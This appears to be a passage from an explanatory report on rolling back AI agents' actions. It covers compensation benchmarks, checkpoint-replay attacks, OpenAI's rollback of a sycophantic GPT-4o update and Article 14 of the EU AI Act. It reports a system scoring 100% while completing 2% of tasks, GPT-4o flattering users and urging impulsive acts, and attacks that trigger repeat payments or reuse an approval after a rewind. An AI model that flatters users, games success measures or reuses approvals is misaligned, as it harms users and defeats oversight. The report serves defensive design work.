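It then adds a summary of its actions to the agent's context so that the agent doesn't act as if the cancelled bookings still existed.

Perera and colleagues added three tasks to an existing benchmark, with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In two of them the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down, either briefly or for good. In the third it books flights for three people, and the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the other two. Each agent tried each task three times, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model:

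| Agent | Brief breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Third booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Same agent, told how to recover | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Robust Agent Compensation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Robust Agent Compensation lost most of its advantage over the plain agents with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The agent that was only told how to recover also handled both breakdowns every time. Every system failed all three attempts at the third task. Perera and colleagues attribute the worse results to the model making up facts. With three attempts per task, a difference of one or two successes may be chance.

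The comparison with SagaLLM also needs caution, because its published code didn't run. Perera and colleagues wrote to the SagaLLM team for help, got no reply, and repaired the code themselves, so their version may be worse than the original. When they removed its limits on one task, it went through ten rounds of replanning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. In a real booking system, each of those might carry a fee. A program that reverses mistakes can also make them quickly, so it needs a cap like any other agent.

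An agent can also score well on a benchmark by doing nothing. In a set of customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, a run counts as a success even if the agent hands the problem to a person, as long as it leaves no stray changes behind. SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of the tasks, while Robust Agent Compensation scored 99% and completed 99%. An operator comparing such systems needs both the success rate and the completion rate.

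Tests of rollback are uncommon. Of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, but only 27 have some rollback mechanism. None of those 27 reports how often recovery succeeded after the agent's stored information went bad, or what resources it took. The share with a rollback mechanism grew from zero in 2023 but was still under 10% in 2026. The survey is a selected sample of work on agents that keep information between tasks, so it can't give a rate for the whole field. However, it included a targeted search for work on rollback and recovery and still found very little.

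### Who writes the compensating step

Robust Agent Compensation lets a programmer, the author of a tool, or the model itself decide which action undoes another. A programmer can list the pairs of actions when setting up the agent. The author of a tool can name the tool that reverses it in its description, so that "book flight" points to "cancel flight" for every agent that uses it. If neither has done so, the software asks the model to pick a compensating tool and work out what details that tool needs.

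Pairing an action with the action that reverses it takes a programmer time, but someone can read and test the pair before anything goes wrong. The pair can become outdated, for example when an airline changes its cancellation rules. A tool's author knows the tool best and has to write the pair only once, but an operator then has to trust that author, as with the safety hints attached to tools.

Letting the model choose the undo steps takes the least setup and can cover tools that nobody has prepared. But the model chooses in the middle of a failure, when a wrong guess does the most harm. It might pick a tool called "cancel trip" that also cancels bookings a person made, or give the tool the wrong hotel's reference number. Sah and colleagues found that a model's undo steps often fail, and that asking it to repair them may not help.

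On seven tasks, Perera and colleagues compared pairs written by people with pairs found by the model, and both succeeded every time. The test was easy for the model because the researchers had supplied a suitable cancelling tool for each action. They didn't run the comparison on the booking for three people. A sensible compromise is to have a model propose the pairs and a person test each one on a harmless example before the agent starts work.

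Some tools have no compensation, and systems handle them differently. STRATUS won't run such a command. Robust Agent Compensation runs the tool freely, on the assumption that it has no side effects. In the travel example, it would cancel four bookings but might leave the email to the client uncorrected, so the client would wait at the restaurant.

Perera and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of a command that prints text, which has no opposite. An agent that stopped at every such command would be useless. They suggest letting the user decide, but haven't built that yet. An operator can already improve on this by marking the tools that only read or print. The software can then run those tools freely and report any other call without a compensation as "not undone", so that a person writes to the client.

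Robust Agent Compensation also reverses everything, even if only one step of five has failed. Its rationale is that the software has already attempted retries and alternatives, so a partial reversal would seldom save the task. Reversing everything is reasonable when the steps depend on each other, as in booking a trip, but it would be wasteful for an agent that had sent 40 correct invoices and failed on the 41st.

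### Rewinding an agent does not rewind the world

Many programs that run agents save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, so the agent can resume after a crash. Restoring one, like rewinding an agent's context, does not undo payments or bookings made since the checkpoint was saved, and the agent may make them again.

*ACRFence* tested whether restoring an agent to a checkpoint after it has completed an action causes it to repeat that action. The tests used Anthropic's Claude Code program running the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without one.

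An attacker can exploit this in two ways. A dishonest service that the agent uses can make the agent crash just after a payment. The software then restores the agent, which pays again with a new reference number, so each crash adds another payment. An employee who can rewind the agent can wait until a manager has approved one action, rewind the agent to just after the approval, and direct it to do something else under the same approval.

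A unique request identifier prevents the repeated payment only if it survives the restore. A restored agent may generate a new one, as the *ACRFence* post for programmers explains, so the software around the agent has to store the original where a restore doesn't touch it and attach it to every repeat of the same action. The software also has to recognise that the new request is a repeat, which is difficult when the agent has changed the wording or order of its steps. If the software can't tell, it should ask a person before sending anything that moves money.

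Like an outbox, the software described in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) never blindly resends a request after a crash if the outcome is uncertain. When it restarts, it keeps the action marked "unknown" and can mark the whole task as needing attention.

In Zhang's design, the software also checks a restored agent's access against its current permissions, so restoring a checkpoint doesn't bring back a key that the operator has withdrawn. Each approval to release sensitive information covers one recipient and one set of contents, and expires when the software sends the information. Zhang doesn't claim that the design can undo irreversible outside effects.

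Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. In 35 of them, restoring the agent to just before the original error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. For example, if an agent has decided to identify customers by surname, taking it back ten minutes won't help unless someone also changes that decision.

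### Withdrawing a model

A developer that finds a fault in a model can restore the previous version, which stops the faulty model from making new mistakes but does not undo the effects of what it has already said or done.

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version, fully released on 25 April, flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI said that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. As a first remedy, the company changed the model's instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

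The restoration met all of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements. OpenAI had the old model, ran the servers, and could replace the faulty version for everyone. But around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and some had used the faulty version for several days. If any of them had left a job or stopped taking a medicine because the chatbot praised the idea, restoring the old model did not undo that. OpenAI could not know who had acted on which reply, so it could correct people's beliefs only by announcing the fault publicly.

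A log of an agent's actions can help its operator find the ones that need reversing. Suppose a shop's refund agent runs on a faulty model for four days and issues 2,000 refunds, of which 30 are wrong. Going back to the older model doesn't recover that money. If each log entry records the model version, the shop can pick out the 2,000 refunds, compare them with the orders and find the 30. Otherwise, the shop has to infer the version from dates, which is unreliable if the developer released the update to some customers earlier than others.

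### Reversing outputs under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can decide not to use them, or can "disregard, override or reverse" their output. That person must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

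These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. An agent that answers a shop's customers and issues refunds would normally not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover it even after those dates.

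The article requires that a person can reverse an output, but not that anyone can reverse its consequences. Suppose a bank's system refuses a mortgage on Monday, the applicant loses the house to another buyer on Wednesday, and a bank employee overrides the refusal on Friday. The bank has met the requirement, but the applicant has still lost the house. To protect the applicant, the bank would have needed to have an employee review the refusal before sending it, or to have some way to make up for the loss.
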